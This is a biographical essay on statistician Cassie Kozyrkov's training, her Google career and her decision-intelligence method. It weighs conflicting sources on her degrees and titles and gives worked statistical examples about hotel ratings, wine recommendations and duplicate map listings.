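# Cassie Kozyrkov: from statistics training to Google's Chief Decision Scientist and independent work

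## Training in economics, statistics and neuroscience

Cassie Kozyrkov is a South African statistician who joined Google in 2014, became its first Chief Decision Scientist, and left in 2023 to advise, write and speak independently. Much of her work concerns decision intelligence. She uses this term, which others also use, for combining data science with the social and managerial sciences to turn information into action.

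Kozyrkov, a statistician who spent almost a decade at Google, treats AI as a matter of human decisions. While still there, she used an example about cats to explain this in *Decision Scope, Artificial Intelligence, and Magic Spells*, a podcast interview for the Alliance for Decision Education, a non-profit that wants schools to teach decision-making. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a person writing the rule by hand. A simple system might sort photographs into "cat" and "no cat". Kozyrkov has an audience play the part of the system and shout an answer for each picture. They agree about the house cat and the dog but disagree about the tiger. Whether a tiger counts as a cat depends on what the system is for, so more computing can't settle it. Someone has to decide, and the same person has to choose the examples and define success.

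From this Kozyrkov concludes that the human is always the only decision-maker. That is partly true by definition, since she uses "decision-maker" only for whoever identifies a need, judges what it is worth and approves the solution. But it does draw attention to whether those people decide well, a question that came up repeatedly in her training.

### Who tells the story

Almost everything public about Kozyrkov's early life comes from Kozyrkov. The fullest accounts are the Alliance interview and Jon Fortt's *How AI can make us better decision-makers, with Cassie Kozyrkov*, a 2025 episode of the podcast *Decoder*. Reshama Shaikh, also a statistician, did a shorter interview in 2018 for the machine learning conference MLconf. Such interviews are better evidence of what Kozyrkov thinks than of why things happened decades ago. She told Fortt that her father got her interested in economics when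 she was about 13, but she told the Alliance that the interest came from an older friend who took the subject up at university. Both accounts can be true, but neither is strong evidence of how her interest began.

Two press profiles add a little information. Jones (2023) spoke to Kozyrkov for a *Fortune* profile, *Google's 'chief decision scientist' explains why she left the company*. The trade publication Datanami profiled her in two paragraphs in *People to Watch 2019* (2019).

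Conferences and websites also publish biographies of Kozyrkov. Four are titled *Cassie Kozyrkov* and come from the technology publisher O'Reilly (2019), the technology site Built In, the accountancy services company CPA.com and the operations research society INFORMS (2025). WomenTech Network and ACLI, the American life insurers' association (2023), published others. Organisers tend to take such texts from the speaker or an agent, and old wording gets reused. The biography beneath Shaikh's interview and the one on the Alliance's page match almost word for word, so two biographies that agree may be only one piece of evidence.

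The only document here from outside this circle is Sommer Lab's *Lab Members*, a useful list of people who have been part of the neuroscience laboratory at Duke University.

### From spreadsheets to Chicago

Kozyrkov traces her interest in data to Microsoft Excel, which she discovered at eight or nine. She used it to catalogue a gemstone collection and soon began acquiring stones to fill rows. In her early teens she learned to record macros (stored sequences of spreadsheet commands) and then to edit them, though nobody told her until several years later that this was programming.

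At about nine she also asked to skip grades, for reasons she no longer remembers, and her parents had to fight the school and the education department for permission. She reached high school at 12 and made friends with pupils in the final year, who then left for university. She told Fortt that she followed at 15 mostly because she wanted her friends back.

Kozyrkov studied economics at Nelson Mandela University, according to both INFORMS and ACLI. Economics was part of the commerce department, so her first year included business management, organisational psychology, operations research and two accounting courses, which she hated. She also majored in statistics. She had no patience for macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. She was more interested in microeconomics, which deals with the choices of individuals and groups, especially where it overlapped with psychology.

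She then transferred to the University of Chicago, where she earned a bachelor's degree in economics. She says the subject taught her the idea of scarcity. Even when money is plentiful, something else is scarce, because people have limited time to live, so someone always has to choose what gets the scarce resource and what goes without.

Kozyrkov had handled data since childhood and expected an easy A in statistics. The data handling was easy, but she found that the rest was philosophy. The hard part is statistical inference, which means drawing conclusions that go beyond the data in hand, with a stated risk of error. If a shop surveys 500 customers, adding up their answers is arithmetic, but saying anything about the customers it didn't ask is inference, and it can be wrong. Kozyrkov defines statistics as the discipline of changing your mind under uncertainty. She told the Alliance that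 many statisticians finish their training without ever hearing it put that way.

Her undergraduate adviser at Chicago was not impressed by the mixture of subjects and had no idea what job Kozyrkov expected to get with it. Kozyrkov replied that she was learning and that it seemed important. The doubt was reasonable, since by her own account the work she was drifting towards had no name yet. She says she also found it awkward to belong to several professional communities that each had a clear identity but knew little about the others. She has since made the argument she lacked at the time, which is that data contain no "why", so the purpose has to come from the person who will act on them.

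### Duke and North Carolina State

After Chicago, where she also worked as a research assistant in cognitive and social neuroscience, Kozyrkov went to Duke University to study neuroeconomics, which draws on economics, psychology and neuroscience to study how the brain makes choices. She jokes that after macroeconomics and microeconomics, this was "nano-picoeconomics". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, neuroscientists studying how the brain makes decisions borrowed formal models from economics and decision psychology, while behavioural economists, who already used psychological findings in their models, turned to neuroscience for further evidence.

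Kozyrkov's training in economics dealt with how to allocate resources, and her training in statistics with how to change one's mind. At Duke she studied how people actually do both. With an apology to practising neuroscientists, she outlined for Fortt the models she had learned as a student. In those models, an evolutionarily older part of the midbrain handles choices driven by basic rewards, such as sugar or avoiding pain, and regions of the prefrontal cortex become involved when someone slows down and calculates. Memory and imagination also contribute, so no single region makes the decision. She concluded that neuroscientists have no idea how we make decisions.

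She drew a more practical lesson from experiments in which the researcher steers the participant's choice. A participant picks red over blue, as the researcher intended, and then sincerely explains that red was a grandmother's favourite colour. The lesson is that people are bad at identifying the reasons for their own choices. Kozyrkov later taught decision-makers to set their criteria before they see any data, which she described to Jones as a guard against confirmation bias. Her years at Duke probably influenced this method.

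Kozyrkov's second graduate school was North Carolina State University, where she studied mathematical statistics. Much of her work there was called machine learning at the time and would be called AI now. She told Shaikh that machine learning is for making a working solution, and statistics is for being sure that the solution works.

Her graduate training also exposed her to both sides of a long-running dispute in statistics. As Kozyrkov describes it, a Bayesian starts with an opinion in mathematical form and uses data to revise it, but must first state which action each possible resulting opinion would lead to. A frequentist uses data to change a decision about action directly, and most introductory courses mainly teach frequentist methods. She compared Duke's place in Bayesian statistics to the Vatican's in Catholicism, and recalled other universities where people thought Bayesians were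 crazy. She considers herself both a Bayesian and a frequentist. That fits with the two textbooks she told Shaikh her graduate schools start students on, Hoff's on Bayesian methods and Casella and Berger's *Statistical Inference*.

### Which degrees

The degrees ought to be the easiest part of the record to pin down, and they are the messiest. Everyone who names the Chicago degree calls it a bachelor's in economics. O'Reilly adds undergraduate studies in statistics, and Kozyrkov speaks of a statistics major, though it is unclear whether she completed it in Chicago. For the graduate years the accounts diverge:

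| Source | Duke University | North Carolina State University |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datanami, 2019 | PhD | Master's and PhD |
| O'Reilly, 2019 | "Graduate studies" | "Graduate studies" |
| Built In, undated | PhD | Master's |
| WomenTech Network, undated | PhD | Master's |
| CPA.com, undated | "Ph.D. ABD" | Master's |
| Jones, 2023 | Partly completed PhD | Master's |
| ACLI, 2023 | Graduate degree, level unstated | Graduate degree, level unstated |
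| INFORMS, 2025 | Degree, level unstated | Degree, level unstated |

Kozyrkov made clear in 2025 that she does not have a PhD. When Fortt asked how many PhDs her two rounds of graduate school had involved, she laughed and said, "No PhDs were harmed in the making of this person." Later in the interview, she described being partway through the North Carolina State doctorate when she went to Google. People have little reason to deny a doctorate they hold, so Datanami, Built In and WomenTech Network were wrong to say she had one. My guess is that someone misread "PhD programme" on a CV as "PhD", but there is no way to tell.

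The Duke laboratory's list also suggests this. Sommer Lab lists Kozyrkov as a rotation student from the Cognitive Neuroscience program in 2011. Rotations are short stays in which new doctoral students try out laboratories, usually in their first year. Some of the other rotation students also appear among the PhD alumni, but Kozyrkov does not. That alone proves little, since she could have finished in a different laboratory. However, neither Datanami nor Built In names a dissertation or research paper to go with the doctorate.

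The list also casts some doubt on CPA.com's "ABD" ("all but dissertation"), which means that a student has finished everything except the thesis, so Jones's "partially completed" is the safer wording. Kozyrkov's story of how Google found her includes two successive Halloweens at North Carolina State, and she joined Google in 2014, so she must have been at the university by the autumn of 2012. If 2011 was her first year at Duke, she had two years at most to finish the coursework and examinations there, unless she was enrolled at both universities at once.

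It is less clear whether Duke gave her a lesser degree. Kozyrkov told Fortt that the Duke programme was "technically a graduate degree in psychology and neuroscience". American universities often award a master's to doctoral students who leave early, which would fit both her description and the biographies that mention degrees without giving their level.

Duke's Graduate School recognised Kozyrkov as an alumna in 2024 by inducting her into its Few-Glasson Alumni Society. According to Duke Graduate School's *Altınay, Patek, Spoel Named 2022 Few-Glasson Inductees*, the society dates from 2016 and honours Duke graduates for their careers, the promise of their current work, or their support of graduate education. Its members include people who left their field altogether, such as a scholar of French literature who became an engineer at Intel, described in Duke Graduate School's *Bezaitis, Dzirasa,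 Pamula Named 2019 Few-Glasson Inductees*. The honour recognises what Kozyrkov did after Duke and is not a substitute for a doctorate.

### Work before Google

Kozyrkov worked throughout her studies, at first to pay for food. She earned money by teaching, as a tutor and substitute high school teacher, and by analysing data. At 17 she was analysing the data in doctoral projects for students who didn't know how to do it themselves. She now calls this "a little bit of a murky area" and cites her youth as an excuse. That work led to statistical consulting for businesses. She also worked as an economic analyst and as a clinical research coordinator, a job that didn't involve statistics at first but later did.

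Kozyrkov's Built In biography lists her as a statistics instructor at North Carolina State, and her CPA.com biography lists work as a decision science lecturer and curriculum developer.

Jones reported that Kozyrkov spent ten years as an independent data science consultant before Google, and O'Reilly said she had spent a decade as "a data scientist and consultant". Datanami placed the ten years after both supposed doctorates, which would mean she had finished all her studies by 2004. This cannot be right, because she was trying out laboratories at Duke in 2011.

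The ten-year figure is plausible if it includes Kozyrkov's student jobs. Counting back from 2014 gives a start in 2004. In 2023, ACLI credited her with 20 years of experience, almost ten of them at Google and the rest split between consulting, data science, lecturing and academia, which implies a similar start date. On that count, she took on consulting work over a period that also included two graduate programmes, several teaching posts and probably part of her undergraduate degree. It is unclear how much of that time she spent working for clients, as she told the Alliance only that there was "a variety" of them.

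## From intern to Chief Decision Scientist at Google

Kozyrkov was partway through her doctorate at North Carolina State when Google noticed her. Her position there was less secure than she knew, because her adviser had just accepted a job at Berkeley and could not bring any students. As she told Fortt, she came to a nine o'clock talk by a Google employee one Halloween morning dressed as a punch card, the stiff card that once held computer programs, with correct Fortran code for printing "happy Halloween". Nobody else in the audience had dressed up. The speaker asked the head of department who the punch card was. The head hadn't seen the costume but guessed it was Kozyrkov, who had come the year before as a sigma field, an object from the mathematics underlying probability.

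The visitor wanted her to apply, at first only for a summer internship. Her adviser told her not to hesitate and said she could finish the PhD at Google. She never finished it, but she still thinks Google was a much better option than starting again with a new adviser.

Kozyrkov said she didn't think she had told this story on a podcast before. The costume may explain why Google noticed her, but her training and years of data work more likely led to the job offer. Weekday, a recruitment site whose list of her jobs appears to be copied from an online CV, lists her at North Carolina State until 2014, which would put the internship in that summer.

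### New York instead of Mountain View

Her formal title was "decision-support intern". The decision support team consisted of statisticians who worked alongside a large engineering group, very close to Google's main source of revenue. Kozyrkov compared the team to a SWAT team. She learned a lot there, applied to stay on full-time and expected to join the team in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters.

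Before moving, she spent a weekend in New York and realised she was about to make a terrible mistake. She had concentrated so hard on getting the offer that she hadn't asked whether she would enjoy living in Mountain View. She loves theatre and had already seen all the plays in Silicon Valley. She rang the recruiter and asked for a job on any team in New York. She criticises herself when she tells this story, because she had studied decision-making for years and still hadn't worked out her own priorities first.

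In another version of the story, she started work in Mountain View and moved to New York a few months later. People sometimes cite the interview with Shaikh for this, but it mentions neither place. Both versions may be true if the first months in Mountain View were the internship. Her remark about the plays suggests that she had spent some time in the area.

Kozyrkov says the decision support team she joined in New York already had a highly regimented approach to decisions. When a click can move billions of dollars, people tend to have settled who is in charge and what they are trying to achieve. She found that teams further from the revenue often hadn't settled either question, and that a wide gap separated the people making decisions from the people handling data.

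She began filling that gap without being asked. Teams had no statistician they could sit down with to talk through a project, so she built an early consulting service. She staffed it by persuading statisticians to give their "20 percent time", the fifth of working hours that Google let employees spend on projects outside their main job. She also made courses and other materials to help decision-makers work with data specialists. Colleagues sometimes asked what she was and why she was doing this. She says the work took a long time to become her job.

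Kozyrkov gave a slightly different reason for the change in a 2023 profile, DataIQ's *The most influential people in data and AI*. She said her research group produced plenty of work on algorithms but much less on how to apply them well. With Fortt, she put more weight on sparing experts from badly specified problems. Both reasons point to the same work, and neither suggests Google had planned the role in advance.

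### Titles and dates

Kozyrkov's first permanent post was as a statistician in Research and Machine Intelligence, Google's research division. Both her own account in DataIQ and the biography on CPA.com agree on that. The sources differ on when she got the later titles:

| Post | CPA.com | Datanami, 2019 | Jones, 2023 | Weekday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | 2014 | 2014 | Not dated | 2014 (no title given) |
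| Chief Data Scientist | 2016 | Not dated | Not mentioned | 2017 |
| Chief Decision Scientist | 2017 | March 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |

2018 is the better date for her promotion to Chief Decision Scientist. Datanami gives a month and published within about a year of the promotion, but its mistakes about her degrees make it weak evidence on its own. Jones and the speaker bureau Speakers Associates also give 2018. She certainly had the title by May 2018, when she used it in *Decision Intelligence with Cassie Kozyrkov*, an interview on Google's cloud podcast, GCP Podcast. CPA.com dates both promotions a year earlier than Weekday does, which looks more like one consistent error than two separate disagreements.

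Some accounts also give Kozyrkov the title "Technical Director." Weekday lists it as a separate job in 2017, but Datanami pairs it with Chief Data Scientist, and O'Reilly's data podcast with Chief Decision Scientist. It was probably her rank, which stayed the same while the more descriptive title changed.

Jones's ten years at Google is a rounded figure. From 2014 to 2023 is about nine years, and ACLI more carefully wrote "almost 10".

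### A post in Google Cloud

In 2018, Kozyrkov described herself to both Shaikh and the GCP Podcast as Chief Decision Scientist for Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organisations. Think with Google, the company's marketing publication, also placed her in that division. She used the same description in DataIQ in 2023, her last year at the company. Later biographies tend to leave out the word "Cloud", which makes the title sound like a post at the top of the whole company.

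Kozyrkov's previous post was probably in the same division. Biographies say that Kozyrkov was Chief Data Scientist in "Google's Office of the CTO", a name that could also suggest a company-wide office. According to Pulse's *Meet Google's team of ex-executives who translate programmer-speak and befriend VIP customers*, Diane Greene founded an office of that name soon after taking charge of Google Cloud in late 2015. It was set up to work directly with the largest customers, such as Home Depot and HSBC. Google Cloud's *Will Grannis*, a profile of the division's chief technology officer, describes his team's work in much the same way.

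Much of Kozyrkov's job was aimed at people outside Google. She told Shaikh that, now that she was with Google Cloud, her mission was to help the whole world make its data more useful. Google Cloud sold computing, so it had good reason to pay someone to do that. She also advised people inside Google, well beyond her own division. A 2018 speaker biography from O'Reilly credits her with advising more than a hundred teams over her time at the company, most closely those in research, Google Maps, and advertising and commerce.

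Jones writes that Kozyrkov guided company leaders towards informed and responsible decisions about AI, and the GCP Podcast biography says she advised "leadership teams". Neither says that this advisory role gave her the power to approve or stop a product. Speakers Associates goes further and says that she built a new function between the research division and the operating business. This may well refer to the consulting service and what grew out of it, but the bureau gives no staff numbers or reporting lines, and it has a commercial interest in promoting her as a speaker.

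### The duplicate cafés

Kozyrkov told Shaikh that one of her favourite projects dealt with duplicate business listings in Google Maps. A search for coffee nearby could return 20 slightly different results for the same café, so the team built a machine learning system to remove likely duplicates. She said the hard part was defining a good score for the system's performance, because one business can have any number of duplicates, and she left that problem as a puzzle for readers.

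A made-up example, not Kozyrkov's, shows the difficulty. Suppose a café appears four times on the map. One listing should stay, so the other three are surplus. But someone could also count pairs of listings for the same place, and four listings make six pairs. A café with 20 listings has 19 surplus entries and 190 pairs. In general, *n* listings give *n* − 1 surplus entries and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster.

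The choice can decide which of two systems looks better. Take a town with one café listed 20 times and ten cafés listed four times each. System A cleans up only the first café, and system B cleans up only the other ten:

| What the score counts | Total in the town | Fixed by system A | Fixed by system B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surplus entries | 49 | 39% | 61% |
| Duplicate pairs | 250 | 76% | 24% |
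| Cafés with any duplicates | 11 | 9% | 91% |

A wins easily on pairs, but B wins on either of the other counts. Which system Google should choose depends on whether one absurdly cluttered search is worse than ten mildly annoying ones, and on how bad it is to delete a real café because it resembles its neighbour, an error that none of these scores measures.

Kozyrkov's second question to readers was how to design a sample for measuring duplication, since nobody can check every listing by hand. Picking listings at random skews the sample, because a café with 20 listings is 20 times as likely to come up as a café with one. An analyst can correct for this by giving each of the 20 listings less weight, but must first find the duplicates to know how many there are. Looking for duplicates within a random one per cent of the database is worse, because the chance that both listings in a pair land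 in the sample is about one in 10,000.

Kozyrkov did not tell Shaikh which score the team chose or how many duplicates the system removed, so the project is better evidence of the kind of problem she worked on than of how much difference she made. It does fit her account that teams needed help because a skilled engineer could build a system that did very well on the wrong score.

Her other favourites included working out how large an experiment must be to detect an effect, and deciding how to pass work between people with different skills. She later worked with Google's People + AI Research team on the data cards playbook, a free, public set of guides and workshops on documenting datasets and checking their quality. She told DataIQ that she was proud of it.

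### 15,000 people and 500 projects

Part of Kozyrkov's job at Google was teaching. According to the GCP Podcast page in May 2018, she had personally trained over 15,000 Google employees in machine learning, statistics and data-driven decision-making. O'Reilly gave the same figure in 2019 and specified that the trainees included executives, engineers, scientists and non-technical staff. By 2023 ACLI gave the figure as "over 20,000", which INFORMS repeated in 2025.

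If these totals are accurate, Kozyrkov trained well over 3,000 people a year up to 2018 and only about 1,000 a year afterwards. A slowdown would make sense, since her job had turned towards customers and conference audiences, but the figures are round and the biographies may be out of date. "Personally trained" is also a loose phrase. INFORMS mentions auditoriums and says Google allotted places in her live workshops by lottery, so many of the 20,000 may have attended only one session in a large room.

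The scale is still believable. Google published the 15,000 figure on its podcast's page, though in a standard biography that probably came from Kozyrkov. Another Google course had reached similar numbers by then. Rosenberg (2018) wrote in *Machine Learning Crash Course* that the company's engineering education team had delivered that course to more than 18,000 employees. Companies count training loosely, though. Google's announcement of the same course elsewhere said that 18,000 had "enrolled", which is a weaker claim.

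The project total is less well supported. The 2018 figure was more than a hundred teams advised. According to ACLI's 2023 biography, Kozyrkov "helped over 500 projects implement decision intelligence best practices", and an earlier INFORMS biography uses almost the same words. By 2025 INFORMS had changed this to work that "impacted more than 500 company initiatives". That is a larger claim than helping projects adopt good practices, though the number is the same. None of these biographies explains what counted as a project or who did the counting.

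### The claim about Google's turn to AI

The 2025 INFORMS biography also says that, as Chief Decision Scientist, Kozyrkov "led the charge in Google's transformation into an AI-first company". This is a much larger claim than those made while she worked there. In 2018 the GCP Podcast called her the innovator behind decision intelligence engineering at Google, and in 2023 ACLI credited her with founding that field and advising leadership on AI strategy.

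The dates don't support the larger claim. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the shift in a letter to shareholders in April 2016, which SiliconANGLE's *Google's Sundar Pichai eyes a shift from "mobile first" to "AI first"* (2016) reported the next day. That October, Pichai's *A personal Google, just for you* (2016) used "From mobile first to AI-first" as a heading. Kozyrkov was then a statistician or, by the earliest dating, a new Chief Data Scientist, and she became Chief Decision Scientist more than a year later.

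It would be fair to say that Kozyrkov helped carry out a change that others had announced, but "led the charge" is promotional language. A company can't become "AI-first" if its staff don't know when machine learning is useful, and she taught thousands of them. The engineering education team was also teaching thousands, though, and the research groups were building the technology.

Kozyrkov may know of stronger evidence that she can't share. She told Jones that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from discussing decisions she had helped make at Google, and the company did not respond to Jones's requests for comment. Jones listed hard choices Google had faced, such as whether to train its chatbot Bard on copyrighted text and when to release it, but did not report that Kozyrkov had a part in either. The agreement is a good reason not to read her silence as a sign that she had little influence,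 but it also leaves the claim of leadership without a named decision to support it.

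## The decision method taught at Google and the origin of decision intelligence

Kozyrkov can't discuss the decisions she helped make at Google, but she has explained the decision method she taught there. She described it in her May 2018 interview on the GCP Podcast, using the choice of a hotel as an example.

Suppose someone tells you that a hotel has 4.2 stars and asks whether you want to stay there. Kozyrkov says you can no longer use the rating to decide. If you already wanted the hotel, you'll notice that 4.2 is more than 4.0, and if you wanted to keep looking, you'll notice that it's less than 4.5. She calls such a choice "data-inspired", a half-joking term that she said people often used at Google, because you looked at numbers but they didn't drive the decision. In a "data-driven" choice, before you see the rating, you settle which rating would change your mind.

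She probably overstates this a little. A frequent traveller who has refused anything below 4.0 for years already has a cutoff and can apply it to a number they have just seen. But people are bad at identifying the reasons for their own choices, as Kozyrkov learned at Duke, so anyone can claim afterwards to have had a cutoff. Writing the cutoff down before seeing the number removes any doubt that it came first.

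### The steps

The method starts with the default action, which is what you will do if you get no more information. For example, if you know nothing about a hotel, your default action is either to stay there or not to.

Next, you imagine that you could know everything and ask which facts you would use. Kozyrkov suggests the average rating, the number of bad reviews, or whether anyone has mentioned bed bugs. Then you set a cutoff by asking what you would do if you knew for certain that the rating was 4.1, or 4.9. This takes imagination but no data, and she warns that it isn't easy.

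You wait until then to ask whether you can get the facts you wanted. If you can, you make the decision by comparing them with the cutoff. If you can get only some of them, you might wrongly abandon the default action or wrongly keep it. You have to decide which mistake is worse, by how much, and how much risk you will accept. Kozyrkov advises calling a statistician only at this point.

### The hotel with numbers

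This example uses invented figures, not Kozyrkov's. A traveller's default is not to book. She would book if she knew that the true average rating across all guests was above 4.3. If it is 4.3 or lower, she wants at most a 5% chance of booking by mistake. She settles all this before looking at the reviews, which average 4.5 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely single ratings spread) of 0.8.

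Whether 4.5 is far enough above 4.3 depends on how many reviews there are. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of reviews. With 25 reviews it is 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16, so the gap of 0.2 is 1.25 standard errors. If the true average were exactly 4.3, luck alone would produce a gap at least that big about 11% of the time. This is the one-sided p-value. It is above 5%, so the default stands and she doesn't book. With 100 reviews the same gap is 2.5 standard errors, luck would rarely produce it, and she books:

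| Reviews | Standard error | One-sided p-value | Action | Chance of rejecting a hotel that truly averages 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.11 | Don't book | 65% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.006 | Book | 20% |

The last column gives the risk of the other mistake. With 25 reviews, her rule gives her about a two-in-three chance of rejecting a hotel that really deserves 4.5. If that risk seems too high, she can wait for more reviews or accept a bigger risk of booking a bad hotel.

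The decision depends on the default action as well as the data. Another traveller with the same cutoff and the same 25 reviews would keep his room if he had already booked and would cancel only on good evidence that the true average was below 4.3. When she sets the cutoff also matters. If she saw the 4.5 average first and then told herself that 4.2 had always been good enough, the p-value for 25 reviews would drop to about 0.03 and she would book.

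All these figures depend on the reviews being a random sample of guests' opinions, which is doubtful. Delighted and furious guests are more likely to write than contented ones, hotels ask happy guests for reviews, and some reviews are fake. Having more reviews doesn't correct this bias. If reviewers are 0.2 stars more generous than guests in general, an average of 4.5 means a true average of 4.3, and a thousand reviews would only make the traveller more confident in the 4.5.

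### What is standard and what is Kozyrkov's

The arithmetic is that of an ordinary significance test. In textbook terms, "the true average is 4.3 or lower" is the null hypothesis, booking a bad hotel is a Type I error, and passing up a good one is a Type II error. In the 1930s, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the idea of a test as a rule for choosing between actions.

Kozyrkov mainly contributed the order of the steps and the vocabulary. Statistics exercises usually give students the null hypothesis, often that some treatment has no effect. She starts with what the person will do by default and asks which facts would make that the wrong choice. A manager who has never heard of a null hypothesis can answer, and the statistician can use the answer to set up the test. She has the decision-maker set the default, the cutoff and the tolerable risks, because data science courses don't teach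 people how to weigh those things.

This order also guards against what statisticians call a Type III error, a correct answer to the wrong question. The name is an old professional joke that adds to the standard Type I and Type II errors. If the traveller's real worry is bed bugs, she can test the average rating correctly, book a hotel that truly averages 4.5, and still get bitten. A stricter threshold or a bigger sample would not have helped. She is likely to catch the problem only at the step where she imagines knowing everything and asks what she would look up.

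### None, a few or many decisions

Kozyrkov also divides data science by the number of decisions to be made, rather than by algorithm as people often do, because a creative data scientist can use any algorithm in any branch. If there are no decisions to make yet, the work is descriptive analytics, which means looking at what is in the data. One or a few important decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to launch a product, call for statistical inference. Many repeated decisions call for machine learning, which produces a "recipe" for making them. Staff at a booking site could use the same data to plot hotel ratings out of curiosity, run a statistical test to decide whether to drop one chain, or build a system that ranks hotels for every visitor.

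This works well for a business but less well for science. An astronomer who estimates a star's age draws conclusions beyond the data, but nobody has to decide whether to launch or cancel something as a result.

In machine learning, the early commitments are different. Before hiring anyone, a leader should say what the system will output, which mistakes matter most, and how well it must perform before launch. Kozyrkov's example is a system that predicts which wines she'll like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop stocks 100 wines and she would enjoy 20 of them. System A recommends 10 wines, including 9 she would enjoy, while System B recommends 40, including 18 she would enjoy.

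A has better precision, because 90% of its recommendations are good, against 45% for B. That suits a poor graduate student, as Kozyrkov once was, who can't afford a bad bottle. B has better recall, because it finds 90% of the good wines, against 45% for A, which suits someone with more money who hates to miss anything. Accuracy, the share of all 100 wines labelled correctly, is 88% for A and 76% for B. But a system that rejected every wine would be 80% accurate, enough to pass an 80% cutoff, one of the figures Kozyrkov mentioned.

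### Splitting the data

Often, though, decision-makers don't know what to ask until they have looked at data. Kozyrkov's slogan for this situation is "split your data", which means using one part only for exploring and the other only for testing.

People who search for patterns will find some. Kozyrkov compares it to seeing Elvis in a piece of toast. She told Shaikh that if you keep putting innocent hypotheses on trial, one will eventually look guilty. If an analyst tests 20 false ideas independently at a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the analyst then retests one that passed on data nobody has looked at, its chance of passing again by luck is 5%.

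She wants everyone in an organisation to explore data, whatever their education. A digital photograph is data too, she says, and people look at photographs without a statistics degree. Most of what they find will come to nothing. If a finding bears on a minor decision, the decision-maker can act on it, as long as everyone is honest that this is intuition. For an important decision, the decision-maker asks for a proper test on the second part of the data. Kozyrkov admits that she got this wrong as a new graduate, because years of being rewarded for using the most complicated tool had taught her to be rigorous whether or not anyone needed it.

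Splitting the data weakens the test. With 60 reviews and the same ratings as before, the traveller's p-value would be about 0.03 and she would book. If she used half of them to explore, the other 30 would give a p-value of about 0.09 and she would stay at home. Kozyrkov argues that most organisations now have so much data that they have no excuse for not splitting it. Google does have that much, but a hospital studying a rare disease may not.

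Holding back data for testing is standard practice in machine learning, and Kozyrkov doesn't present it as her invention. She adds a company-wide rule about who may look at which data, and when.

### Microwaves and cooks

Kozyrkov told the podcast that machine learning is two disciplines, though people often mistake it for one. Researchers build the algorithms, like engineers who build microwaves. Applied teams use the algorithms to solve problems, like cooks in a kitchen. A cook needs to know what the customers want, whether the ingredients are good, and whether the food tastes right, but doesn't need the microwave's wiring diagram. A company that staffs its first AI team entirely with researchers is like a kitchen that hires only microwave engineers, and it would be lucky if some of them turned out to love cooking.

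She recommends hiring people who know the business, engineers who can prepare the data, and statisticians who can check the results. She says the company may not need researchers, because academia and Google Cloud already build the tools. This advice suited her employer, Google Cloud, but it was sensible for a firm with a common problem, such as sorting invoices, though less so for one whose problem no existing tool could handle.

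She acknowledged that testing the output also has limits, and compared training examples to a student's textbooks. A student who is supposed to learn calculus but gets textbooks full of Japanese and English word pairs will learn something other than calculus. Similarly, a system can be expected to succeed only in the world that its training examples represent, so someone has to check those examples.

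### The course

In 2018 Kozyrkov told the podcast that Google had plenty of internal training on decision intelligence, that little existed elsewhere, and that the company would start sharing its training. The material released included *Making Friends with Machine Learning*, a course previously limited to Google employees. It was on YouTube by 1 July 2022, when a blogger recommended all six hours of it in Agile Jazz's *Machine Learning* (2022). That September, KDnuggets reposted Kozyrkov's guide to the videos as *Everything You’ve Ever Wanted to Know About Machine Learning* (2022). The guide numbers the videos from 000 to 120. Most last one to five minutes, and the course is also available in four long parts.

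The course teaches concepts and leaves out most of the mathematics and programming. Only one video is titled "Decision Intelligence", but the order of the rest is shaped by the method. The middle of the course follows "the 12 steps of AI". Step 1 covers what counts as good behaviour for the system, how to measure it, and the criteria for launch. Step 2 is data engineering and step 3 is data splitting. Students don't choose an algorithm until step 5 or train a model until step 6. Step 9 is testing, with p-values, and the last steps cover running the system, trying it on live traffic and monitoring it.

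The guide quotes praise from students, including a program manager who usually felt "extremely stupid" in such classes but understood over 90% of the content in this one. KDnuggets took the text from Kozyrkov, who had no reason to include criticism. The comments are decent evidence that she teaches well, but they don't show whether her students went on to make better decisions, which would be much harder to measure.

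### Who founded decision intelligence

Kozyrkov's early biographies made modest claims about her role in decision intelligence. The one beneath Shaikh's 2018 interview called her "the force behind bringing the practice of Decision Intelligence to Google", which implies that the practice already existed elsewhere. The podcast's biography, which called her an innovator, also limited the claim to Google. *Entering the Era Of Decision Intelligence*, posted by the blogger Low (2019) in August 2019, reproduced an article in which Kozyrkov described decision intelligence as "a new academic discipline". By 2023 the biography on the ACLI site said that she "founded the field of Decision Intelligence at Google".

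The computer scientist Lorien Pratt has a good claim to an earlier method of decision intelligence. *Introduction*, the first chapter of an O'Reilly handbook that Pratt co-wrote, says that she and Mark Zangari invented decision intelligence in 2008, six years before Kozyrkov joined Google. They had asked hundreds of decision-makers what they most wanted from technology, and repeatedly heard that it was help with decisions. They first called their method "decision engineering". The handbook doesn't date the change of name, and it says that "decision intelligence" was in print by 1994, in a sense that Pratt and Zangari didn't know about.

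Her method also differs from Kozyrkov's. Pratt has a team draw a diagram that runs from possible actions, through the events they would cause, to the outcomes the team wants, along with factors the team doesn't control. The O'Reilly handbook's example is a choice between ordinary coffee and bird-friendly, fair-trade coffee. The team looks for data only after drawing the diagram, so Pratt, like Kozyrkov, puts the decision before the data. But Pratt mainly asks what an action will lead to, whereas Kozyrkov asks what evidence should change someone's mind. Kozyrkov's method doesn't explain why the traveller's cutoff should be 4.3. A diagram linking the hotel to a good night's sleep might help her choose a cutoff, but Pratt's steps don't include a way to judge whether 25 reviews are enough.

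Pratt and Kozyrkov also define the field's scope differently. Pratt's handbook focuses on people choosing actions with help from technology, and excludes deciding whether a picture shows a cat, which is Kozyrkov's favourite example. Kozyrkov includes systems that automatically make millions of decisions.

The best argument for Kozyrkov is that she seems to have developed her approach independently of Pratt. She told Shaikh that it had no name when she and her colleagues started, and that it only later became known at Google as decision intelligence. Her teaching differed enough from Pratt's diagrams to make that believable. She also taught the approach to thousands of people, and building up a field can count for as much as naming it. If "at Google" limits the claim to a practice inside the company, she has a strong case.

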